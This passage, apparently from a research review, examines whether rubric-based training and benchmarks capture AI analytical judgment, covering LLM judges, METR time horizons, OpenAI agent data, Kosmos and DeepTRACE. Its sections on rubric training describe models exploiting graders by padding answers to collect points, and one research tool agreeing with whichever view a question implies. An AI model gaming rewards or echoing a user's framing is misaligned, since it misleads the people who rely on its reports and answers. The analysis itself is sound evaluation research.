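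These experiments used fairly small models and mostly short answers, but graders of professional work also make mistakes that a model could exploit. In *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge graded 312 spreadsheets in which more than a fifth of the important cells didn't match the reference version. Using a rubric based only on the request and the source file, the judge passed 42.6% of them. A more carefully built rubric reduced this to 29.5%. Some of the reference versions contained errors, so the true rates may differ. The experiment also didn't include training a model against either rubric.

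### Rubrics that reward the wrong things

A more accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their original medical model with the version they had trained using the stronger judge. A panel of judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

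About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including certain content, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. A model can therefore raise its score by adding material, much as the extra paragraph did for memo A in the minimum-wage example. The preferences the panel gave without a rubric aren't ground truth either, and the team ran each training configuration only once.

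*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the results of training the small model Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. Coverage, the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes this decline to the practice of adding up points. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

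The incentive to mention more items was already visible before training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then varied one thing at a time:

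| Training method | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Adding up points for separate criteria | 26.0 |
| Same, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group is met | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 36.8 |

Length alone doesn't explain the fall, since shorter answers barely helped. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, so adding up points must be part of the cause. In science, though, the same grouping recovered little. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics leave out important faults, may account for some of the remaining loss.

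The effect also depends on the kind of task. The same additive method lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Judges who saw no rubric overwhelmingly preferred the trained writing model. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but the result shows that rubric training doesn't always make answers worse.

### Evidence that the training transfers

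Supporters of rubric training argue that it teaches general habits, such as tracking many requirements and checking one's work, which should help with other open-ended tasks. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, has published some of the best evidence for this.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, trained the openly available model Kimi-K2.7 on 1,465 tasks based on long professional documents. They began by training it to answer as it would if it had seen written feedback on an earlier attempt, then used rubric rewards for two more rounds. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, report on two other models. One trained on prompts with many detailed instructions, and the other on simulated customer support. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026)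 tests a model after training on science rubrics. All four models improved on tests outside their training tasks:

| Training tasks | Test | Grader in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional documents | GDPval | Same LLM judge as in training | 0.571 | 0.746 |
| Detailed instructions | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | The benchmark's own judge | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| Customer support | Toolathlon (long tasks with tools) | The benchmark's own protocol | 18.8% | 25.6% |
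| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Answer key | 33.5% | 38.8% |

The GDPval gain is the largest and the most relevant to professional work, but it is weak evidence of better judgment. The same judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, graded both the training and the test. The average had already reached 0.742 before the rubric rewards began. Most of the gain came from a drop in the number of tasks that earned nothing, from 54 of 220 to 10. Among tasks that earned any credit, the average rose only from about 0.76 to 0.78. In one case, the original model had worked out a complete solution but never saved it to a file. Saving the file matters to a client, but it doesn't require better analysis. The final score comes from one of three test runs, because the team set aside two in which about 40% of the attempts stopped after a single message.

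Some of the improvements look like better reasoning. In a task about the savings from a machine, the original Kimi model applied a formula to all of a warehouse's cases. After one round of training with rubric rewards, it first worked out which cases the machine handled, and its estimate of the payback period rose from seven months to the correct 10.3 months. Deciding what a number refers to is part of analytical judgment, although this question had a right answer.

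The MultiChallenge and Toolathlon gains are harder to explain as exploitation, because each benchmark used its own grading method. However, the gains come from single training runs, and the biggest improvement on MultiChallenge was in remembering earlier instructions. This skill is close to what the model had practised and quite different from weighing conflicting evidence.

Tests with answer keys almost entirely rule out the possibility that a model raised its score by exploiting an LLM judge. Besides the GPQA result in the table, *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) report gains on GPQA and other exams. But a model's exam scores can rise while its open-ended answers get worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on science rubrics raised the GPQA score by 3.6 points but lowered appropriateness by 11.2.

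Other transfer results are smaller. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on instruction-following rubrics produced gains on another instruction test, but they weren't statistically significant. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote its own questions and rubrics from existing texts and graded its own answers. Its scores rose by one to five points on tests of health advice, creative writing and instruction following, and didn't fall on ten other benchmarks.

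### Three explanations for a gap

Suppose that a model's scores on graded deliverables rise after training but its answers to open questions don't improve. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Too little training signal for judgment.** The model really has become better at professional work, but little of its training rewarded good judgment. Rubrics may not cover it, or the model may never produce the good answers that a reward could reinforce.
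- **Exploitation of the grader.** The model has learned what earns points, and its deliverables are no better than before.
- **Training on tasks that resemble the benchmark.** The model has improved at the benchmark's kind of task but not at professional work in general.

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained AI research assistants to write reports using rubrics built around instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. DeepResearch Bench, one of the tests on which they reported results, uses the same four criteria. This is a legitimate way to train a model to write such reports, but it makes the score weaker evidence about other kinds of analysis.

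To tell the explanations apart, researchers could take a model from before and after training and have independent experts grade both versions without knowing which is which. The experts would need to check the substance closely, since a habit that fools an LLM judge might also fool a hurried person. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Benchmark's own tasks | New kinds of deliverable | Open questions |
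|---|---|---|---|
| Too little signal for judgment | Better | Better | No better |
| Exploitation of the grader | No better | No better | No better, or worse |
| Resemblance to the benchmark | Better | Little better | No better |

If the trained version did better in all three columns, the training would have transferred. To confirm that the signal was missing, researchers could add training that rewards sound weighing of evidence and see whether answers to new open questions improve. Real training could also involve all three causes at once, which would make the pattern less clear.

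Existing experiments cover only parts of this table. Regrading with stronger judges has revealed exploitation in small models, mostly those trained with weak judges. Some evidence also suggests that resemblance isn't the whole explanation. After one round of training with rubric rewards, the share of GDPval tasks on which Kimi earned at least 90% of the points rose from 20.0% to 33.7% in four sectors that its training hadn't covered, although the judge was the same. Mercor (2026), the company behind APEX, reports that a model it trained on tasks from another of its benchmarks improved on APEX's medical cases, even though the training set had no medical tasks. Mercor made both benchmarks, so their rubrics may follow similar conventions.

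None of these experiments had experts grade a model's answers to contested questions before and after training. They also don't show how much of a leading model's score comes from exploitation, since the results depend heavily on the training judge and the rubric. For example, Noeri's tuned model scores about ten points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on PRBench, but the scores alone can't show whether that lead reflects better professional reasoning, closer adaptation to the rubrics or both.

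## Judgment tasks in AI research

AI research includes work that a program can check, such as making training code run faster, and work that it can't, such as judging whether an experiment was worth running. That makes it a good field for comparing the two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has given models tasks of both kinds. OpenAI has published estimates of how often AI agents (models that work through many steps with tools) finish the jobs its researchers give them.

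### Time horizons on checkable tasks

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

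chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

where k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on half of four-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks.

METR's latest results, published on November 20, 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), show that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

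The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

METR designed its standard tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so they leave out much of what makes real research difficult. In METR's earlier work, agents did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR scored their output as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

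### Designing evaluations

The November update adds more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored these evaluations. Designing an evaluation involves several of the decisions that make up analytical judgment. The designer has to choose a question worth answering, find a task that tests the intended ability, and foresee how a model might score well without that ability.

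Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements may be consistent if the bar is a minimum standard that a design can meet without being useful to METR.

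The strength of this evidence depends on how many designs METR's researchers scored, which Newsroom America doesn't report. A model that produces a useful design 14% of the time would have a 5% chance of producing none in 20 designs, and a model that does so 3% of the time would have the same chance of producing none in 100.

A count of useful designs can also hide progress. Suppose that the quality of a model's designs follows a bell curve, and that a design is useful only if it exceeds a fixed level:

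| Average quality, relative to the useful level | Share of designs that are useful |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below | 0.1% |
| 2 standard deviations below | 2% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 16% |
| At the useful level | 50% |

Each step improves quality by the same amount, but a researcher who sees a few dozen designs would hardly notice the first step. People who judge models by using them every day face the same problem. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how someone may ask a model to design an experiment and find that the result isn't good enough as it is. They learn little from this about whether the model is close to being good enough.

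The researchers who scored the designs also know things that a model may not, such as which questions METR most needs to answer and which tests it has already tried, so even a capable person from outside METR might produce few useful designs at first. The result suggests a level gap between this task and coding, but to confirm it, METR would need to show that people design better evaluations from the same instructions. The result doesn't show rank disagreement, because it includes no ranking of models by the quality of their designs.

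### Scoring philosophical arguments

In METR's other judgment task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Because METR compared the models with people, this result is better evidence of a level gap. The arguments probably come from LMCA, the set of rated arguments that Epoch AI includes in its capability index, since METR (2026) had used LMCA as one of five tasks when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

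*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which introduced LMCA, proposes that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially when considered alongside existing arguments and theories. For example, philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, but those on both sides consider many of the same arguments important. The same can apply to contested empirical questions. Two economists who disagree about minimum wages could agree that counting 36 studies twice is a mistake.

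The dataset has 287 positions and 763 critiques of them written by people, according to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which used it to test other models. A human rater gave each critique seven scores from 0 to 1. These cover its overall quality, how central its target is to the position, how strongly it counts against that target, its correctness, its clarity, how much dead weight it contains, and whether it sticks to a single issue. The model being tested gives its own seven scores. If the human rater gave the critique at least 0.5 for clarity, the model's error is

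error = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

where each term stands for the absolute difference between the model's value and the human rater's. For less clear critiques, only overall quality and clarity count, with equal weight.

Suppose, with invented ratings, that a critique sounds stronger than it is. The human rater gives it 0.7 overall, 0.8 for centrality, 0.6 for strength and 0.8 for correctness. A model gives it 0.9 overall, for strength and for correctness, and agrees with the rater on everything else. The product of centrality and strength is 0.48 for the rater and 0.72 for the model, so the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.158. A model that overrates critiques that sound strong would make errors like this repeatedly, although it would get credit for agreeing about weak critiques.

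This method still uses one person's ratings as a kind of reference answer. A model that disagrees with the rater about a subtle argument loses points even if it is right. Another person with the same philosophical training might match the rater more closely, partly because the two share assumptions. So some of the models' shortfall could come from different standards rather than worse judgment.

Even so, models usually match or beat people on METR's coding tasks but do worse than people here. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the people doing the two sets of tasks had different skills, and the gap doesn't show that the two sets rank models differently.

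When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. But on a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. These are failures of framing and weighing evidence in a model that was excellent at checkable work. However, METR observed them in one model on one task, so they are only weak evidence of a general gap.

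METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), another summary of the MIT Technology Review article.

### The tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18 and subtitled "The jagged frontier", reports on agents doing actual research. "Jagged" refers to the agents' uneven performance across tasks. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and how often agents completed such tasks without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

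An agent that asks one sensible question and then does excellent work might not count as completing a task without intervention. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the increase can't be attributed to better models alone. The figures would understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder tasks as their trust grew, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suit agents.

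With two success rates for each month, it is possible to fit METR's type of curve and estimate a time horizon. The calculation below places each band at the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

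The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are much less certain because they lie far outside the bands OpenAI reported. Still, the curve flattened, with k falling from about 1.0 to 0.66. Task length therefore seems to explain less of the failure rate than it did in March, and agents may be failing for other reasons, such as missing information or unclear instructions.

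Results for different kinds of work also suggest that judgment isn't the main obstacle. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. Engineers can test such code by checking its speed and outputs, whereas monitoring requires noticing that something looks wrong. If judgment were the main obstacle, agents should have done better at the coding than at the monitoring.

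One explanation is that serving code has to fit into a large existing system, and engineers know many things about that system that nobody has written down. METR points out that most real work draws on this kind of context, which its own tasks deliberately exclude. Monitoring may also be easier than it sounds, because an agent that reports no problems will usually be right if most training runs have none.

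OpenAI's data therefore show a difference between tidy and messy work more than a weakness in analysis. They don't establish a level gap for analytical judgment, and they can't be used to detect rank disagreement because they don't compare models from different companies. The harder judgments may also be missing from the data. OpenAI says in an earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

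### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He compares METR-style horizons with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, he estimates that the benchmark horizon at 80% success is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

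He also estimates that the most capable models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by its two bands. But the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they don't compare one company's internal results with another company's stronger model.

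Naam responds to three objections. The first is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. His benchmark horizons are extrapolated from that index rather than taken directly from METR results, and they seem too high. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach up to 27 hours at 50% success. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, and if k is 1, it is a quarter as long, or about seven hours. That is about 34 times the internal figure of 12 minutes, instead of 133 times. The correction is rough because METR's new tasks are harder than the ones behind the original trend, but it suggests that much of the larger gap comes from the extrapolation.

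Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case those two companies' internal data understate what the best agents can do. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has published less detailed figures than OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) doesn't fill the gap, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A lead for Anthropic could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with themselves.

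The remaining objection concerns impossible tasks. Researchers sometimes assign work that nobody could complete, for example because the data don't exist or the idea doesn't work. Benchmark makers try to remove such tasks. A small share of them has a surprisingly large effect on an 80% horizon, as this invented example shows. The agent has a four-hour horizon on tasks that are possible, and k is 1:

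| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 hours | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 3.2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 2.8 hours | 15 minutes |
| 19% | 2.5 hours | 3 minutes |
| 20% | 2.4 hours | None |

If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, no agent can succeed 80% of the time. But impossible tasks would have to make up just over 19% of the total to produce a ratio of 33 by themselves, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

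The two sets of horizons also measure human time differently. The people who attempt METR's tasks have little context, and METR says its estimates probably exceed the time an expert would need. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, the same job would count as longer on METR's scale than on OpenAI's, which would inflate the ratio even with no difference in what the agent can do.

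Naam is right that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as the length of real task an agent can handle reliably. But his figures don't show how much of the difference comes from analysis, so they aren't evidence of a level gap in judgment or of rank disagreement.

### BenchBench

The best hint that rankings disagree comes from a small experiment, described in Strange Loop Canon's 2026 blog post *Introducing BenchBench*, in which models wrote tests for each other. Each model received a report on existing benchmarks and had to create a new benchmark that was solvable but hard for leading models. Models that failed were shown what had gone wrong and tried again in further rounds.

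GPT-5.2 was the only model to succeed. Its benchmark, Reimbursement Forensics, contains packets of travel expenses with complications such as duplicates and voided receipts, and solvers must calculate the total to reimburse in cents. GPT-5.4 was the best at solving the other models' benchmarks, but its own policy and governance tasks often turned into simple checklists. Gemini 3.5 Flash was better than Claude Opus 4.6 at creating benchmarks but worse at solving them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, two of the strongest models at the time, tended to produce tasks that were either too easy or unsolvable.

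A good creator has to judge what other models will find difficult, which is a different skill from solving difficult problems. The reversals therefore fit the idea that a ranking on well-defined tasks can mislead people about performance on more open-ended work.

But the evidence is very thin. The post names six models and doesn't give the number of tasks. Only one of the six succeeded as a creator, and a model picked at random would differ from the best solver five times out of six. The reversal between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Opus 4.6 could also disappear with more attempts. Strange Loop Canon calls the project an early effort that needs repeating with many more models.

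Even if the result holds, it would show that models rank differently at solving tasks than at creating them, which does not establish that they rank differently on professional deliverables than on contested questions. Answering a contested question requires weighing conflicting evidence, but creating GPT-5.2's winning benchmark, which has a single numerical answer, required little of this.

### Whether the gap is growing

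In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will do more to determine the pace of AI's effects. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks and thinks a fuller understanding needs much more work.

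Such a gap could plausibly grow because developers can use reinforcement learning to improve coding and mathematics faster than abilities that are hard to grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

The latest models are still improving on verifiable tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on these tasks.

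Open-ended abilities are improving too. Kinniment and colleagues found progress on hard-to-score tasks, and models rose from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar in only about a year. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. However, the gap between performance on graded and open-ended work can grow even while models improve at both.

The rates of improvement give mixed support for a growing gap. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon grows almost fourfold in seven months. Over the same length of time, the implied 50% horizon for OpenAI's delegated tasks grew somewhat more slowly, by a factor of 2.6, and the implied 80% horizon grew by a factor of only about 1.3. The changing mix of assignments could account for some of the difference, and the comparison concerns messy work rather than judgment.

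METR's judgment results can't yet answer the question either. Crossing a threshold has no obvious equivalent in hours, so we can't tell whether it represents faster or slower progress than a doubling of the time horizon. In a better test, the same experts would score evaluation designs by people, old models and new models, without knowing which model wrote which design. If the newer models had gained less on people in evaluation design than in coding, the level gap would be growing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's claim is about this kind of gap, not about rank disagreement.

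## Synthesis and contested research questions

AI research assistants search the literature, analyse data and write reports with citations. To do this well, they have to combine findings that may conflict and decide what the evidence shows. This synthesis is closer to answering a contested question than most of the tasks METR and OpenAI measured.

### Statements in Kosmos reports

Kosmos is a research system from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad aim, and for up to 12 hours it runs many copies of two agents, one that analyses data and one that reads papers. It then writes three or four reports that cite code or a paper for every statement.

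*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 102 statements from three reports by origin. Expert scientists tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or to find support for it in the literature. They couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts below are the only ones that fit the published percentages.

| Origin of the statement | Supported | Accuracy |
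|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

If synthesis statements were really as accurate as the others, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. The size of the gap is much less certain, because with only 19 synthesis statements, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

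Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos often confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, which is close to the mistake many human teams made in the immigration experiment. The experts also noted that it tends to make excessively strong claims, as one of the paper's examples shows. Kosmos received chemical measurements from the brains of mice, some of which had been cooled, and concluded that cold brains recycle more of the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The scientists who collected the data had reached the same conclusion, and for the 15 most affected chemicals Kosmos's estimates matched theirs almost exactly. But Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the brains were making building blocks from scratch. Testing that requires measuring rates over time, and the data only showed quantities at a single point in time.

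The Kosmos experiment doesn't establish a level gap, because nobody checked human scientists' statements in the same way. Interpretations also leave more room for disagreement than calculations, so an expert who "refuted" one may have read the evidence differently. Experts refuted 42% of Kosmos's synthesis statements, and 39% of conclusions in the immigration experiment departed from the majority view. The material was very different, but the similar figures suggest that Kosmos's 58% accuracy on synthesis statements may be less bad than it sounds.

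Checking statements one at a time also leaves out framing. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't show whether Kosmos chose the most useful analyses, and that the direction Kosmos takes depends on how the scientist words the aim.

### Answers to debated questions

With Kosmos, a scientist chooses the questions and prepares the data. Ordinary users more often ask a research tool about a public controversy. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited how nine publicly available search and research tools handle such requests. Its 303 questions included 168 from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of contentious issues. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and labelled each statement as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the view implied in the question. It also rated the answer's confidence from 1 to 5.

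An answer is one-sided if it lacks either statements for the view or statements against it, and overconfident if it also has a confidence rating of 5. A citation is accurate if the cited page supports the statement. The table gives the results for the five tools in their "deep research" or similar modes, which search at length and write long reports.

| Tool | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Accurate citations |
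|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 79.1% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 50.3% |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 0.0% | 62.1% |

Copilot was never overconfident, but its answers were almost always one-sided. Perplexity's ordinary search mode gave one-sided answers to over 83% of the debate questions and sounded very confident more than 90% of the time. Its research mode was rarely both one-sided and overconfident, but most of its answers still left out one side. A cautious tone is therefore poor evidence that a tool has considered the opposing case, and it could easily mislead a grader who rewards hedging.

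The measure of one-sidedness is crude. An answer counts as balanced if it includes a single sentence about the other side, however badly it weighs the two. On a question where nearly all the evidence points one way, a one-sided answer may be the right one. The wording of a question can also invite a one-sided answer. One question is, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A list of reasons answers the question as worded, although a good analyst would challenge the premise.

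In a more worrying example, the researchers framed the same debate in opposite ways, and GPT-5's research mode gave a one-sided answer each time, agreeing with whichever view the question implied. The evidence was the same in both cases, so at least one answer must have weighed it badly. This is a single example, though, and the paper doesn't report how often the model did this.

The tools also differed widely in how well their sources supported their statements. The share of relevant statements with no support in any listed source ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to more than 90% for Perplexity and Copilot. GPT-5 also judged whether the sources supported each statement, and on a sample of 100 its judgments correlated with human ones at only 0.62, so the extreme figures may be too high. The results describe the tools as of August 27, 2025. Their makers have since moved to newer models, which may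 behave differently.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Most debated questions never get a final answer against which to check a grader, but research proposals sometimes do, because someone can carry them out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), by Si and colleagues, builds on earlier work in which experts judged AI-generated research ideas more novel than ideas from human experts. The team recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some generated by a language model. Reviewers then scored the finished projects, and the team compared these scores with the ones the same ideas had received as proposals.

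*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps the reasoning of published studies, lists the changes in score:

| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more after execution than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Before execution, the AI ideas led on expected effectiveness by 6.00 to 4.83. Afterward they trailed by 4.13 to 4.78, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that the AI ideas lost their apparent lead and may have fallen behind.

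If the score after execution is closer to an idea's real quality, reviewers had overrated the effectiveness of AI ideas by almost two points and got human ideas about right on average. Because the errors differed, the ranking before execution was misleading. Reviewers may still have misjudged individual human ideas, since large rises and falls in score can cancel out in the average.

The way the AI produced its ideas may explain part of the difference. It generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ran a tournament to pick the best, whereas human experts don't sort through thousands of candidates before submitting one. Choosing from so many favours good ideas, but also ones that only look good on paper.

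Reviewers may also apply higher standards to finished work. Before execution they had to guess whether an idea would work, and afterwards they had experimental results. But this was true for both kinds of idea, so it can't by itself explain why the AI ideas fell further. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the team also ruled out changes researchers made to the ideas during execution as the cause.

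The study is limited because one researcher's attempt at an idea can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea, and because people still judged the finished projects. It also compares AI with humans rather than one model with another, so it can't show rank disagreement between models. It does show that experts can prefer the wrong group of proposals when they have to grade without seeing results. People grading memos on minimum wages always have to do this, because nobody can run the policy twice to see which memo was right.

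### Rating economics papers

The evidence so far points to weaknesses in AI judgment or in people's ability to grade it. A comparison of AI models with paid reviewers is more favourable to the models. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes their reviews. Usually two experts rate each paper on seven criteria, giving percentiles relative to other serious research in the same area. They also give a range they are 90% confident contains the right value.

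In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same instructions and papers. Each model received one prompt per paper, with no web search and no second attempt. The main results compare GPT-5 Pro with the experts on 45 papers.

On overall quality, two experts' ratings of the same papers had a rank correlation of 0.43. GPT-5 Pro's ratings correlated with the experts' average at 0.52. This overstates how well it did, because an average of several ratings contains less random error than a single rating. To estimate how well GPT-5 Pro would agree with one expert, the correlation has to be reduced:

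corrected correlation = observed correlation × √((1 + 0.9 × agreement between two experts) ÷ 1.9)

where 1.9 is the average number of experts per paper. For overall quality the result is 0.44, almost the same as the agreement between two experts. Klotzbücher and colleagues report this corrected figure only for the overall rating, but the formula can be applied to the other criteria too:

| Criterion | Two experts | GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average | Corrected to one expert |
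|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

On most criteria, GPT-5 Pro agrees with an expert at least as well as another expert does. The main exception is claims and evidence, the criterion closest to weighing evidence. That may be a coincidence, because the difference of 0.07 is small relative to the uncertainty in these figures. The 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation of 0.52 runs from 0.26 to 0.70.

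GPT-5 Pro looks worse on ordinary correlation than on rank correlation. Rank correlation considers only the order of the papers, while ordinary correlation also considers how far apart their ratings are. On overall quality, the ordinary correlation is 0.57 between two experts but only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average. GPT-5 Pro ranks papers about as well as an expert does, but it tends to rate very good and very bad ones closer to the middle. It also rated papers 6.4 percentile points higher than the experts did overall, and 17 points lower on open science, which covers practices such as sharing data.

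The written critiques diverged more. For 14 papers, the team compared GPT-5.2 Pro's list of the most important problems with the experts' main concerns. The model found nearly all of those concerns on some papers, but on others it missed important ones or raised problems that weren't on the experts' list. *Results*, a page from the same project, points out that the experts' list includes only the concerns that evaluation managers considered most important, so an unmatched criticism may still be valid. GPT-5.2 Pro also decided which of its own criticisms matched the experts', and the team was still checking those decisions by hand.

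*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. GPT-5 Pro's ratings do not show this weakness. They matched experts' ratings of how far papers advance knowledge more closely than the experts' ratings matched each other. A model may be able to rate originality without writing much about it, or the earlier results may no longer apply to stronger models.

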